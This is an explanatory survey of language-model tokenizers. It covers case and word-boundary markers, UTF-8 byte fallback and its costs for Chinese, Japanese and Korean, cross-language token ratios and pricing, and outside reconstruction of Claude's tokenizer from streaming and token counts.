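Alasdair Forsythe's *TokenMonster* (2023) brought reversible case markers to tokenizers for language models and added a token that deletes the space before the next word, so a vocabulary entry stored with a leading space also works in the middle of a word. In its "strict" mode, "However", "however," and "HOWEVER!" all use the same token for the word, with other tokens for the capitals and spacing. Forsythe recommends this mode for small or undertrained models, reasoning that a simpler system is quicker to learn, even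 though it uses more tokens.

Semenov and Popel, in *InCa and InDia* (2025), reduced the number of markers differently. Their program builds a dictionary of each word's most frequent casing and marks only the words that differ from it, so "Paris" needs no marker but "PARIS" does. Their method did best in several tests with artificially corrupted text, and where it tied with other methods, the tokenizer trained on their data was more stable.

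### One sentence, step by step

Land and Meister use markers for word boundaries as well as capitals, in a design inspired by reverse-engineering of Claude's tokenizer. Earlier schemes also tried to record spacing separately. One they cite, from 2012 and for Japanese and Korean voice search, marked whether a piece had a space on its left and right, so a word still had different forms depending on what surrounded it. Land and Meister's design marks the edges of a word whether or not there is a space.

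The tokenizer adds a boundary marker, shown as ¦ in the examples, and the two case markers ↑ and ⇑. It first cuts the text into spans of a single kind, such as a word, a run of digits, a run of punctuation or a space. Then it applies four rules:

1. A word gets a boundary marker on both sides.
2. A run of digits or punctuation gets a boundary marker only on a side that touches a space.
3. If a word is entirely in capitals, or has only its first letter capitalised, the tokenizer lower-cases it and puts the matching case marker in front of the opening boundary marker.
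4. The tokenizer deletes any single space that lies between two boundary markers, ignoring a case marker that stands between them.

Land and Meister's own example is "Ash caught 3 SolidGoldMagikarp. WOW!"

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Cut into spans | Ash / ␣ / caught / ␣ / 3 / ␣ / SolidGoldMagikarp / . / ␣ / WOW / ! |
| Add boundary markers | ¦Ash¦ / ␣ / ¦caught¦ / ␣ / ¦3¦ / ␣ / ¦SolidGoldMagikarp¦ / .¦ / ␣ / ¦WOW¦ / ! |
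| Add case markers | ↑¦ash¦ / ␣ / ¦caught¦ / ␣ / ¦3¦ / ␣ / ¦SolidGoldMagikarp¦ / .¦ / ␣ / ⇑¦wow¦ / ! |
| Delete the spaces | ↑¦ash¦ / ¦caught¦ / ¦3¦ / ¦SolidGoldMagikarp¦ / .¦ / ⇑¦wow¦ / ! |

The result has seven stretches, one fewer than with ordinary leading spaces. BPE then builds its vocabulary within the stretches as usual. A long name like "SolidGoldMagikarp" would still break into several tokens.

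To get the text back, the program turns every pair of neighbouring boundary markers into a space, deletes the markers that remain, and applies the capitals. It puts a space between "ash" and "caught", which have two markers between them, but not between "SolidGoldMagikarp" and the full stop, which have only one.

This is why the tokenizer treats punctuation differently from words. If a comma had markers on both sides, "the, cat" would become ¦the¦¦,¦¦cat¦, and decoding would add a space before the comma. Under the actual rule it becomes ¦the¦,¦¦cat¦, which decodes correctly. Two words can't cause the same problem, because adjacent letters always form one word, even when they come from different alphabets, as in "Δx".

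A word gets a case marker only if it is entirely in title case or entirely in capitals, and only if lower-casing it and then restoring that pattern gives back the original exactly. "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "PhD" fit neither pattern, so they keep their capitals and get no case marker.

The second condition excludes words with the Turkish dotted capital İ. "İstanbul" is in title case, but the lower-case form of İ does not convert back to the same character, so the tokenizer leaves the word unchanged. Land and Meister found no other common example. A single capital letter fits both patterns, and the tokenizer uses the title-case marker for it.

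Scripts that don't put spaces between words, such as Chinese characters, Japanese kana and Thai, never receive boundary markers, and neither do emoji.

### What markers did to the vocabulary

Land and Meister trained tokenizers on five gigabytes of web text in each of six languages: English, German, Finnish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Every tokenizer had 34,685 entries. They built each one twice, once with BPE and once with MinGram, a different method for choosing a vocabulary. These are the BPE results:

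| What gets markers | Change in characters per token, six languages | English entries duplicated by a space | English entries duplicated by capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (leading spaces) | baseline, 4.10 | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| Words | −9.3% | 0 | 36.4% |
| Words and punctuation | −2.2% | 0 | 36.2% |
| Words, punctuation and digits | −0.5% | 0 | 35.8% |
| Words, punctuation, digits and capitals | −0.3% | 0 | 33.6% |

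(Fewer characters per token means more tokens for the same text. Both members of a duplicate pair count.)

With leading spaces, a quarter of the English vocabulary consists of pairs that differ only by a space. Merging each pair would free about 4,400 of the 34,685 entries for other tokens. Even so, replacing leading spaces with markers did not reduce the number of tokens needed to cover text, and marking only words increased it noticeably. With word-only markers, a space next to a number or punctuation mark remains a separate stretch, so the example sentence has ten stretches instead of eight. Marking punctuation and digits as well removes most of the increase but does not meaningfully reduce the token count below that with leading spaces.

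The markers create duplicates of their own. A piece of a word can now have a marker on its left, on its right, on both sides or on neither, so it can take up four vocabulary entries. The "er" that ends "jumper" and the "er" in the middle of "interest" may be different tokens. Land and Meister point out that this can be useful, because a string such as "ing" often means something different at the end of a word than in the middle.

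Separate markers eliminate the duplicate vocabulary entries caused by spaces, but most of those caused by capitals remain. When Land and Meister added case markers, the share of entries duplicated by capitals in English fell only from 35.8 to 33.6 percent. BPE can still merge a case marker with the word after it, so a frequent form like "The" can end up with its own entry again. Mixed-case strings also keep their capitals.

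The effect on whole words is clearer. When common English test words had no space in front, the tokenizer with leading spaces kept about 8 percent of them whole, while the tokenizers with markers kept about 65 percent whole. A marker tokenizer encodes a word the same way at the start of a message as in mid-sentence.

Land and Meister also tested a shared vocabulary for English and Korean, to see whether the freed entries would go to the language with less training text. In a tokenizer with 64,000 learned entries, trained on 80 percent English and 20 percent Korean text, using markers shifted about 1,000 entries from Latin script to Korean. This is a modest shift, since the vocabulary already had 28,000 Korean entries.

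### What markers did to prediction

To test whether duplicates affect a model, Land and Meister trained language models of 298 million parameters in English, Korean and Russian. They trained three models for each combination of language, scheme and vocabulary method, each from a different random starting point, and compared their scores in bits per byte.

| What gets markers | English, BPE | English, MinGram | Russian, BPE | Russian, MinGram | Korean, BPE | Korean, MinGram |
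|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (leading spaces) | 0.8853 | 0.8837 | 0.5503 | 0.5492 | 0.8543 | 0.8477 |
| Words | −0.0085 | −0.0074 | −0.0071 | −0.0058 | +0.0003 | +0.0027 |
| Words, punctuation and digits | −0.0053 | −0.0032 | −0.0068 | −0.0066 | +0.0003 | +0.0023 |
| Words, punctuation, digits and capitals | −0.0060 | −0.0077 | −0.0081 | −0.0093 | +0.0003 | +0.0021 |

(The first row gives bits per byte; the others give the difference from it. Lower is better.)

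Every marker scheme improved prediction in English and Russian, by 0.4 to 1.7 percent. These gains are small but consistent enough across the three runs to be statistically significant. Adding case markers to the other markers improved prediction slightly more in all four English and Russian comparisons. Better compression can't explain the gains, since the words-only scheme used about 9 percent more tokens for English and still gave the best English score with BPE.

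Land and Meister interpret the result as a sign that duplicates do harm that compression does not reveal. The Korean results don't fit that interpretation well. The Korean vocabulary had the most space duplicates of the six languages, 38.8 percent, but removing them brought no improvement, and the slightly worse scores are within the noise. Land and Meister call the difference between the languages an open question and recommend testing markers in each language before adopting them.

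The results also don't show whether the gains came from removing duplicate vocabulary entries or from telling the model explicitly where words begin and end. Markers do both, and the boundary information might help prediction even if the vocabulary stayed the same. A control could separate the two effects by adding boundary information without removing the duplicates. Larger models may gain less, because they have more training text from which to learn that "the" and "The" are the same word. Nobody has yet run this comparison at a larger scale.

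### How markers might help or hurt with letters

Land and Meister did not test spelling or counting. Apparently nobody has published a test of letter skills on models that differ only in whether their tokenizer uses markers. Such a test would need the same words in lower case, title case and capitals, and models that can already spell fairly well, which a model of 298 million parameters may not. Judging by the rules, markers could both help and hurt letter skills, but for now these effects are hypotheses.

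The clearest likely benefit is that a model has fewer spellings to learn for each common word. With boundary markers, "strawberry" is ¦strawberry¦ both at the start of a message and mid-sentence, so letter counts learned in one place apply in the other. The total number of spellings doesn't shrink, because the vocabulary stays the same size and other strings fill the freed entries, but the model has more training text from which to learn each common word's spelling.

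Markers could also make letters themselves more uniform. The capital "R" in the strawberry question becomes a case marker followed by the same token as a lone lower-case r. Spelled-out words benefit too, assuming that the vocabulary has an entry for each marked letter:

| Text | Tokens with leading spaces | Tokens with markers |
|---|---|---|
| s t r | s / ␣t / ␣r | ¦s¦ / ¦t¦ / ¦r¦ |
| s-t-r | s / - / t / - / r | ¦s¦ / - / ¦t¦ / - / ¦r¦ |
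| S-T-R | S / - / T / - / R | ↑ / ¦s¦ / - / ↑ / ¦t¦ / - / ↑ / ¦r¦ |

If a tokenizer includes the leading space in a token, the t in "s t r" and the t in "s-t-r" are different tokens. Separate word-boundary markers make them the same token, so what a model learns from words spelled with spaces applies directly to words spelled with hyphens.

The last row of the table shows the first drawback, which is that each capital spelled out singly may need its own case marker. "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y" takes 19 tokens with leading spaces (ten letters and nine hyphens), but 29 if every letter needs a separate marker. The model could also omit any of the ten markers, which would turn that capital into a lowercase letter. BPE may well merge the marker with common single letters, which would bring the count back to 19, but "S" and "s" would then again be unrelated entries.

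Separate markers can also make capitals harder to count. "STRAWBERRY" reaches the model as ⇑ followed by ¦strawberry¦. To count its capitals, the model has to combine the marker, which means that every letter is a capital, with the length of the word. The length comes from the second token, where Acharya and colleagues could barely detect it. For "Strawberry", the marker alone gives the answer.

A case marker may also make words in capitals harder to spell, because it allows longer tokens. RoBERTa's tokenizer breaks "ACKNOWLEDGEMENT" into six tokens averaging 2.5 letters each, so a model has few letters to learn for each token. With a case marker, the word could become one token of 15 letters, and Uzan and Pinter found that GPT-4o had more trouble locating a letter the longer the token that held it. However, capitalized pieces like "KN" and "LED" are rare in training text, and Jain and colleagues'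 translation results suggest that models can handle such pieces badly. It is hard to guess whether a model would spell better from the short pieces or the familiar word.

Boundary markers raise a similar problem within words. They fuse with a word's first and last pieces, so a word and its plural may have less in common than they do with leading spaces. With leading spaces, "jumpers" can be "␣jumper" + "s", and the first token is the same as the one for "jumper". With markers, "jumper" is ¦jumper¦, while the plural would start with ¦jumper, without the closing marker, so the model would have to learn the same six letters for both tokens. But a closing marker also identifies the piece that ends the word, which should help with questions about its last letter.

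Changing how spaces attach also changes the order in which BPE merges letters, and merge order carries some information about spelling. Sato and Sasano estimate that it contributes 25.2 percentage points of probe accuracy for tokens that begin a word. They didn't test boundary markers, and their results don't indicate whether markers would increase or decrease this information.

Markers could remove evidence that models use to learn spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald argued that models learn a word's letters from seeing the word split into tokens in different ways, and markers make those splits more alike. The loss is probably small, because most of the variety they counted came from misspellings and word variants, which markers don't affect.

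## Byte encodings and the cost of Chinese, Japanese and Korean

Chinese and Japanese have no capital letters and put no spaces between words, so the markers described above help little. Korean does use spaces, but the boundary markers did not improve prediction there. The bigger problem in all three languages is the number of characters. English needs fewer than a hundred symbols, while the main Unicode block of Chinese characters, which Japanese also uses, has 20,992, and the block of Korean syllables has 11,172. A vocabulary of 32,000 entries can't list them all and still have room for words. Most tokenizers therefore use bytes to represent characters that are missing from the vocabulary.

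### How UTF-8 writes a character

Unicode gives every character a number, and UTF-8 turns that number into one to four bytes. A byte has eight bits and 256 possible values, usually written as two hexadecimal digits.

| Character | Unicode number | UTF-8 in bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 72 | **0**1110010 | 72 |
| 中 ("middle") | 4E2D | **1110**0100 **10**111000 **10**101101 | E4 B8 AD |
| 강 (the syllable "gang") | AC15 | **1110**1010 **10**110000 **10**010101 | EA B0 95 |

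(Numbers are hexadecimal. The bits in bold are fixed by the standard, and the rest spell out the character's number.)

In UTF-8, a byte that starts with 0 is a complete character, while a byte that starts with 1110 begins a three-byte character whose other two bytes each start with 10. These fixed bits let a program find where characters begin and end, but they take up 8 of the 24 bits in a three-byte character. The two-byte form has room for only 1,920 characters, so Chinese characters, Japanese kana and Korean syllables all take three bytes. The first byte indicates little more than the script. According to *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, by Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026), the main Chinese block uses only six different first bytes and the Korean block only four.

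### Three ways to use bytes

BPE can start from bytes, as it does in the tokenizers of OpenAI and Qwen. The UTF-8 encoding of 中 is the three bytes E4, B8 and AD, which often occur in a row in Chinese text, so BPE training merges them into one token. Further merges produce whole words. A rare character may never be fully merged, in which case it remains two or three tokens.

Other tokenizers build their vocabulary from whole characters and reserve 256 tokens for the single bytes, which they use only to write characters that have no entry of their own. *Yi* (2024) describes Chinese-English models that have 64,000 vocabulary entries and handle rare characters this way. The byte tokens never merge, so a character without an entry always takes three tokens, or four if it is one of the very rare ones with a four-byte code.

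The third kind of model reads only bytes and has no other vocabulary, so that every Chinese character takes three steps.

A tokenizer without byte tokens loses any character missing from its vocabulary. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), on the Korean model HyperCLOVA, gives the example of 프로젝트, the Korean word for "project". A character-based vocabulary had no entry for its third syllable, 젝, so the model could not understand headlines containing the word.

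### The cost of a ten-character sentence

The sentence 我想买去东京的火车票 means "I want to buy a train ticket to Tokyo". It has ten characters and therefore 30 bytes. The English version has 37 characters, including spaces, and nine words.

| Tokenizer | Chinese tokens | English tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes only | 30 | 37 |
| Fallback, with no entry for any of the ten characters | 30 | 9 |
| One entry per character | 10 | 9 |
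| Entries for common words (我 / 想 / 买 / 去 / 东京 / 的 / 火车票) | 7 | 9 |

The second row is the worst case. Even a small vocabulary usually has entries for characters as common as 我 ("I") and 的 (a grammatical particle), but older models still came close to it. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) measured 3.8 tokens per Chinese word for Llama 2. At that rate, the seven words here would take about 27 tokens. Baichuan2, whose tokenizer was trained on much more Chinese text, used 1.6 tokens per word, which would make about 11.

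In the first row, a byte-only model uses fewer tokens for the Chinese sentence than for the English one, because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter. Byte fallback puts Chinese at a disadvantage only because the same vocabulary has whole-word entries for English.

Real counts from newer tokenizers fall around the last two rows. University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) counted tokens for "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." and its translations:

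| Language | Characters | Bytes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 52 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Chinese | 13 | 39 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Japanese | 22 | 66 | 28 | 17 | 22 |

GPT-4's tokenizer uses 15 tokens for 13 Chinese characters, so it must split at least one of them. GPT-5's uses 12, so at least one of its tokens covers more than one character. These counts come from one sentence, but larger samples show similar results. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8's tokens cover 3.84 bytes on average on Chinese Wikipedia, and that 64 percent of them are single characters. At that average, the ten-character sentence would take about eight tokens.

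Word entries save tokens, but a model can work without most of them. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) forced Qwen 2.5 7B to read Chinese one character at a time. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 to 74.2 percent on a general knowledge test and from 78.8 to 76.8 percent on maths problems.

### Token ratios between languages

Researchers compare languages by tokenizing translations of the same text and dividing each language's token count by the English count, so a ratio of 2 means twice as many tokens as English. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. They still found more than fourfold differences with models that read characters or bytes. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) examined how these differences affect the prices of commercial models, extending an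 earlier comparison of English and Japanese to 21 more languages.

The most extreme ratios belong to languages with little text online. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

| Tokenizer | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 1.85 | 2.40 | 3.64 |
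| Mistral 7B (2023) | 1.52 | 2.40 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.70 | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | 0.90 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.84 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.36 |

(Tokens relative to the English text under the same tokenizer.)

With the two Chinese companies' tokenizers, Chinese takes fewer tokens than English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Japanese still takes the most tokens of the three, nearly twice as many as English.

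Câmara left out a seventh tokenizer for these languages because its counts were misleading. The tokenizer, from the Brazilian model Tucano, cannot encode unfamiliar characters as bytes. It replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a single "unknown" token, which lowered its token counts.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) repeated the measurement for Chinese on 1,997 news sentences, with tokenizers in use in 2026. The last column gives the number of English tokens that would correspond to a 128,000-token context window filled with Chinese.

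| Tokenizer | Chinese ratio | English equivalent of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.95 | 135,000 |
| Qwen3 | 1.03 | 124,000 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.09 | 117,000 |
| Claude, fifth generation | 1.15 | 111,000 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5) | 1.26 | 102,000 |
| Llama 3 | 1.31 | 98,000 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.40 | 91,000 |

French took more tokens than Chinese with six of these seven tokenizers. The OpenAI tokenizer's ratio is 1.26 here and 1.13 in Câmara's table, so the choice of text alone can change a ratio by a tenth or more.

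If the price per token is the same, input that costs $1.00 in English costs between $0.95 and $1.40 in Chinese. Price tiers can widen the gap. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the prompt has up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 beyond that. Serval simulated an agent that adds 5,000 tokens of English at every turn and sends its whole history each time. Its prompt passes 200,000 tokens at turn 41. With Gemma 3's ratio of 1.09, a Chinese version would pass that limit at turn 37, and from turn 37 to turn 40 each request's input would cost 2.18 times as much as in English.

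Ratios are a poor guide when comparing companies, however, because buyers care about the price of the whole document. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) points out that dividing by a tokenizer's own English count makes any tokenizer that is inefficient in English look better. Claude's ratio of 1.15 is lower than OpenAI's, but its tokenizer used 84,000 tokens for Serval's English text, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000.

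The University of New Mexico attributes Chinese's good results to the amount of Chinese text online, and the gap between Llama 2 and Baichuan2 also suggests that the mix of training text matters more than the script. The training mix is probably not the whole explanation, because *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages, and still found a wide range of ratios after controlling for the amount of data and the vocabulary size.

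### Tokens that hold part of a character

BPE that starts from bytes can merge them across character boundaries. Most Korean syllables share a handful of first bytes, so a space followed by one of those bytes is a very frequent pair, and the training loop may merge it early. The rest of the syllable then merges with something else, which can leave further fragments. In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, Land and Arnett (2025) describe an extreme case in Thai, where 42,831 of the 64,000 vocabulary entries they trained combined whole characters with parts of others.

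GPT-4o's tokenizer has 874 such tokens. One of them is the byte 95 followed by two line breaks. Since 95 is the last byte of 강, this token could finish that syllable and end the paragraph if it came after the bytes EA and B0. It could also finish any other character that ends in 95.

As a remedy, Land and Arnett allowed merges only within one character or between complete characters. With GPT-4o's pre-tokenisation rule, this cut the average number of mixed tokens in a vocabulary from 5,193 to 183, and the text took slightly fewer tokens.

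Some tokens that encode only part of a character get hardly any training. BPE keeps the intermediate products of its merges, so a two-byte fragment stays in the vocabulary even if the tokenizer nearly always merges it into the full character. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found many such fragments among the tokens that appeared rarely or never in models' training data.

Fragments also let a model write invalid text. If it writes the token for E4 and then a space, the E4 byte doesn't correspond to any character. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that any vocabulary containing an incomplete character can produce malformed sequences. Software usually displays a replacement character, a question mark in a black diamond, in place of the invalid bytes.

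A correct answer can also appear garbled on screen. Chat programs show text as the model writes it. If each of the three bytes of 中 is a separate token, a program that decodes tokens one at a time shows three replacement characters. The character displays correctly if the program waits for all three bytes before decoding. Firestone and colleagues trace this bug through several widely used programs for running models, including vLLM and SGLang.

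### When a model has to spell a character in bytes

In *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), Moon, Oba and colleagues measured how reliably models complete characters. They trained a model of 355 million parameters on 80 billion tokens, nine-tenths of them Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 entries, so it often had to use bytes. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but its ability to write valid UTF-8 did not level off until 4.2 billion.

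A model can produce valid bytes that form the wrong character. Given a sentence and the first bytes of the next character, the model completed the right character 60.3 percent of the time at the end of training. Its mistakes were often characters with a similar meaning or a shared component. In 51 of the failures, the model assigned the correct bytes a higher overall probability, but it chose a wrong byte early on, always following a given first byte with the same second one. Four-byte characters were much harder. Given only the first byte of one, the model wrote the same two-hearts emoji in all 43 trials, because that was the only four-byte character in its training data.

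A program can block invalid bytes as the model writes, but this does nothing about valid bytes for the wrong character.

Moon and colleagues then ran the test on ten open models, and the larger models were not much better at choosing the right character. Llama 2 7B, which has a small vocabulary and a byte fallback, chose the right character 33.1 percent of the time. Qwen3.5 9B almost always wrote valid UTF-8 but chose the right character only 0.5 percent of the time. Moon and colleagues think small vocabularies give a model more practice with bytes. That is plausible, but it also means the test measures large-vocabulary models on something they rarely have to do. Zhang, Tong and colleagues report that 99.4 percent of Chinese characters in Qwen3.8 never pass through separate bytes.

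Splitting text into bytes can help with tasks on individual characters. *EXECUTE* tested Llama 3.3 on Amharic, an Ethiopian language whose characters the tokenizer mostly splits into bytes, and on three forms of English, including one forced into single bytes and one in which a cipher replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character.

| Task | Amharic | English | English in bytes | English in cipher |
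|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a character | 97.8 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |
| Delete a character | 97.6 | 67.5 | 78.8 | 98.9 |
| Insert a word | 92.8 | 96.6 | 1.4 | 97.1 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 96.4 | 75.2 | 39.4 | 98.0 |

(Percent correct.)

The cipher made the model's results in English nearly perfect, although it had presumably never seen English written that way. *EXECUTE* attributes this to the model's unfamiliarity with the enciphered strings. A model that recognises "there" tends to write real words rather than strings like "thebreb", but with an unfamiliar string it just follows the instruction. Splitting ordinary English into bytes helped much less and ruined the results on word tasks, where the model sometimes repeated itself endlessly. Exposing the letters is evidently not enough if the model has had no practice with text in that form.

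### Bytes do not show how a character is built

Nearly two-thirds of Qwen3.8's tokens on Chinese text are single characters, so the model has direct access to most characters. This makes tasks that move whole characters around easier in Chinese than in English. On *EXECUTE*, Qwen 2.5 32B averages 83.6 in Chinese and 77.3 in English.

Counting is still hard, however. Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to count, locate or reverse Chinese characters without written reasoning, and it got 6 to 23 percent right, depending on the task. This fits the earlier evidence that seeing the items and counting them are separate problems.

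What a Chinese reader sees and the model doesn't is the inside of a character. The character 晚 ("evening") consists of 日 ("sun") on the left and 免 ("avoid") on the right. The bytes don't show this:

| Character | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 晚 (evening) | E6 99 9A |
| 日 (sun) | E6 97 A5 |
| 免 (avoid) | E5 85 8D |

Neither component's full byte sequence occurs in that of 晚, though 晚 and its component 日 ("sun") both begin with E6. The shared byte isn't quite an accident, because Unicode orders its main block of Chinese characters by traditional dictionary heading, which puts the "sun" characters near one another. A model could learn a weak clue to the "sun" component from this, but the bytes contain nothing about the other component or the strokes.

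Korean syllables are built from letters called jamo. There are 19 possible initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 endings (27 consonants or clusters, or none), which gives the 11,172 syllables in Unicode's Hangul Syllables block (19 × 21 × 28). Unicode orders them by initial consonant, then vowel, then ending. The last byte in UTF-8 repeats every 64 characters rather than every 28, so syllables with the same ending can have different last bytes. For example, 강 ("gang") ends in the byte 95, while 갱 ("gaeng"), which has the same final consonant, ends in B1. A model can work out the letters from the bytes only by learning the arithmetic or memorising syllables one at a time.

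*EXECUTE* tested eleven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on these parts, using the traditional components of characters for Chinese and Japanese and the jamo for Korean.

| Task | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a character into its parts | 16.4 | 9.2 | 66.4 |
| Combine parts into a character | 22.8 | 20.3 | 63.9 |
| Say whether a character contains a part | 81.1 | 86.4 | 96.6 |

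(Best score of any model, in percent. Guessing gets half of the third row right.)

The models did much better on the yes-or-no question, perhaps because they could often answer it from meaning. *EXECUTE* gives the example of 樟 ("camphor tree"), whose meaning suggests that it contains 木 ("tree") but not that it contains 章 ("chapter"). Korean scores were higher, either because Hangul is simpler or because training text spells out jamo more often. Even so, these models split Hangul syllables far less reliably than they spelled English words.

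Other tests show similar gaps. *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters* (2024) used a benchmark of more than 14,000 characters and found that models tended to recognise the first component and miss later ones, much as they recall the first letter of an English token best. *CNM-BERT* (2026) tested encoder models, which read text but don't write it, on characters missing from their vocabulary. Models given only tokens scored at most 14.0 on how a character's parts were arranged and 7.4 on its main component. A model also given each character's decomposition scored 76.0 and 56.1.

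A more direct test is whether a model learns about a character's structure when it reads bytes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads only bytes and compared the two without written reasoning:

| Chinese task | Original, tokens | Converted, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two characters | 13.0 | 50.5 |
| Delete a character | 62.0 | 94.5 |
| Count a character's strokes | 63.0 | 47.0 |
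| Give the pronunciation | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Choose a character that sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 |

(Percent correct.)

The converted model became much better at handling whole characters but worse at tasks that require knowledge of their strokes and sounds. Its score on naming a character's main component rose by 5 points, which Zhang, Tong and colleagues treat as no real change. Letting the models reason in writing did not reverse the losses. The drop may be due more to the conversion than to the use of bytes, because the model had to relearn every character as a sequence of three tokens, with far less text than in its original training. A model trained on bytes from the beginning might do as well as the original on these tasks, but it would still have to learn strokes from text that describes them.

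A small typing error in Korean can change all of a syllable's bytes. In an example from *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), someone typing 감기 ("a cold") swaps two letters of the first syllable and gets ㄱㅁㅏ기. A Korean reader sees the same three letters, slightly out of order. In UTF-8, however, the syllable's three bytes have become nine, three for each separate letter, and may include none of the original bytes.

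### Encodings designed around scripts

Land and Arnett propose replacing UTF-8 as the starting point for BPE. Their encoding, SCRIPT, writes every character as two tokens. The first gives the character's block, such as Latin letters or a portion of the Chinese characters, and the second gives its position within the block. They cap each block at 1,448 characters, the number of Latin letters in Unicode, so the 98,687 Chinese characters need at least 69 blocks. SCRIPT needs 468 block tokens and 1,448 position tokens, compared with 256 tokens for bytes. BPE then merges these tokens, but only into complete characters or sequences of complete characters.

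| Language | Bytes, before merging | SCRIPT, before merging | Bytes, after merging | SCRIPT, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.69 | 2.00 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| Japanese | 2.74 | 2.00 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Korean | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0.583 | 0.582 |
| English | 1.01 | 2.00 | 0.215 | 0.215 |

(Tokens per character in a tokenizer with 256,000 merges, with GPT-4o's pre-tokenisation rule.)

With that many merges, the starting point hardly affects the length of ordinary text. SCRIPT's advantages are that rare characters that never get merged take two tokens instead of three or four, and that none of its tokens mix parts of different characters. A model could still produce malformed output in principle, by writing a block token and not following it with a position. Land and Arnett did not train a language model with SCRIPT, so nobody knows yet whether it improves one. The encoding also gives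 a model no information about what a character is made of, because a position in a list is as arbitrary as a byte.

Jang and colleagues did train models, though small ones of about 120 million parameters, which took characters or parts of characters as input without BPE. They compared 16 encodings in Chinese, Korean, Tamil and Georgian. Many of the encodings work for only one of these languages, so they trained five models for each of 38 combinations of language and encoding. All models for a given language were trained on the same text. In Chinese, shorter encodings predicted text better, with a correlation of 0.91 between an encoding's length and its error. Breaking characters into their components, for example 悬 ("hang") into 县 and 心, did no better than its length would suggest.

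The best encoding for Korean wrote every syllable as exactly three jamo (letters), with a blank for a missing final consonant. It beat even the encoding that used one token per syllable, which needed fewer than half as many training steps for the same text. A variant without the blank lost the advantage, so Jang and colleagues suspect that the fixed length matters as much as the letters do. The three-jamo encoding is as long as UTF-8, and it makes the letters of 강 separate tokens in the model's input. That ought to make Korean spelling tasks easier, but Jang and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text.

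## Claude's tokenizer as a working example

The evidence on markers so far comes from small models that researchers trained for the purpose. Claude, Anthropic's family of commercial models, appears to use case markers, boundary markers and byte fallback. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it appears to combine them with a small vocabulary. These descriptions are tentative because Anthropic has not published the tokenizer of Claude 3 or any later model. The company has confirmed a few facts, and outsiders have inferred the rest, mostly by counting tokens.

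### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 with "an updated tokenizer that improves how the model processes text". It warned that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. The announcement does not include the size of the new vocabulary or the kind of processing that improved.

*【Day 11】新世代 tokenizer*, by the Taiwanese developer Chill 77 (2026), quotes the company's documentation as saying the increase is about 30 percent. The documentation also says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7.

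The case marker is the only part of the design that Anthropic has shown publicly. Its 2025 interpretability papers, which trace how its models compute their answers, mention a special "Caps Lock" token. Their diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku also show a token for words in title case. Land and Meister based their own case markers partly on these examples. Anthropic's papers predate Opus 4.7, so they can't show whether the new tokenizer kept these tokens.

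### Watching Claude write

*Tokenization counts* (2024), a study of arithmetic, reports that the tokenizer used before Claude 3 had about 65,000 entries and treated numbers unsystematically. Some three-digit numbers had their own token and others didn't, which suggests ordinary BPE with no special rule for digits.

In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, Rando and Tramèr asked Claude 3 to repeat a string and watched the reply arrive over the network in small chunks. To check that the chunks were tokens, they had Claude repeat "asdfasdfasdf" with the reply capped at one token, then at two, and got "as" and "asdf". Anthropic also always billed for three more tokens than there were chunks.

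Streaming Claude's replies shows where one token ends and the next begins, which counting tokens cannot do. But it only shows how Claude splits text it writes, which can differ from how its tokenizer would split the same text on input. It also requires a generated reply for every string, and works only as long as Anthropic streams one token at a time.

### Recovering a vocabulary from counts

Anthropic offers developers an interface that counts the tokens in a message without generating a reply. Anthropic describes the count as an estimate that may differ slightly from actual use. Sander Land, who also worked on the marker experiments with Meister, used these counts to reconstruct the tokenizer. His 2026 essay, *On the biology of Claude's tokenizer*, describes the research, and his program *ctok* uses the reconstruction to compute Claude's token counts offline.

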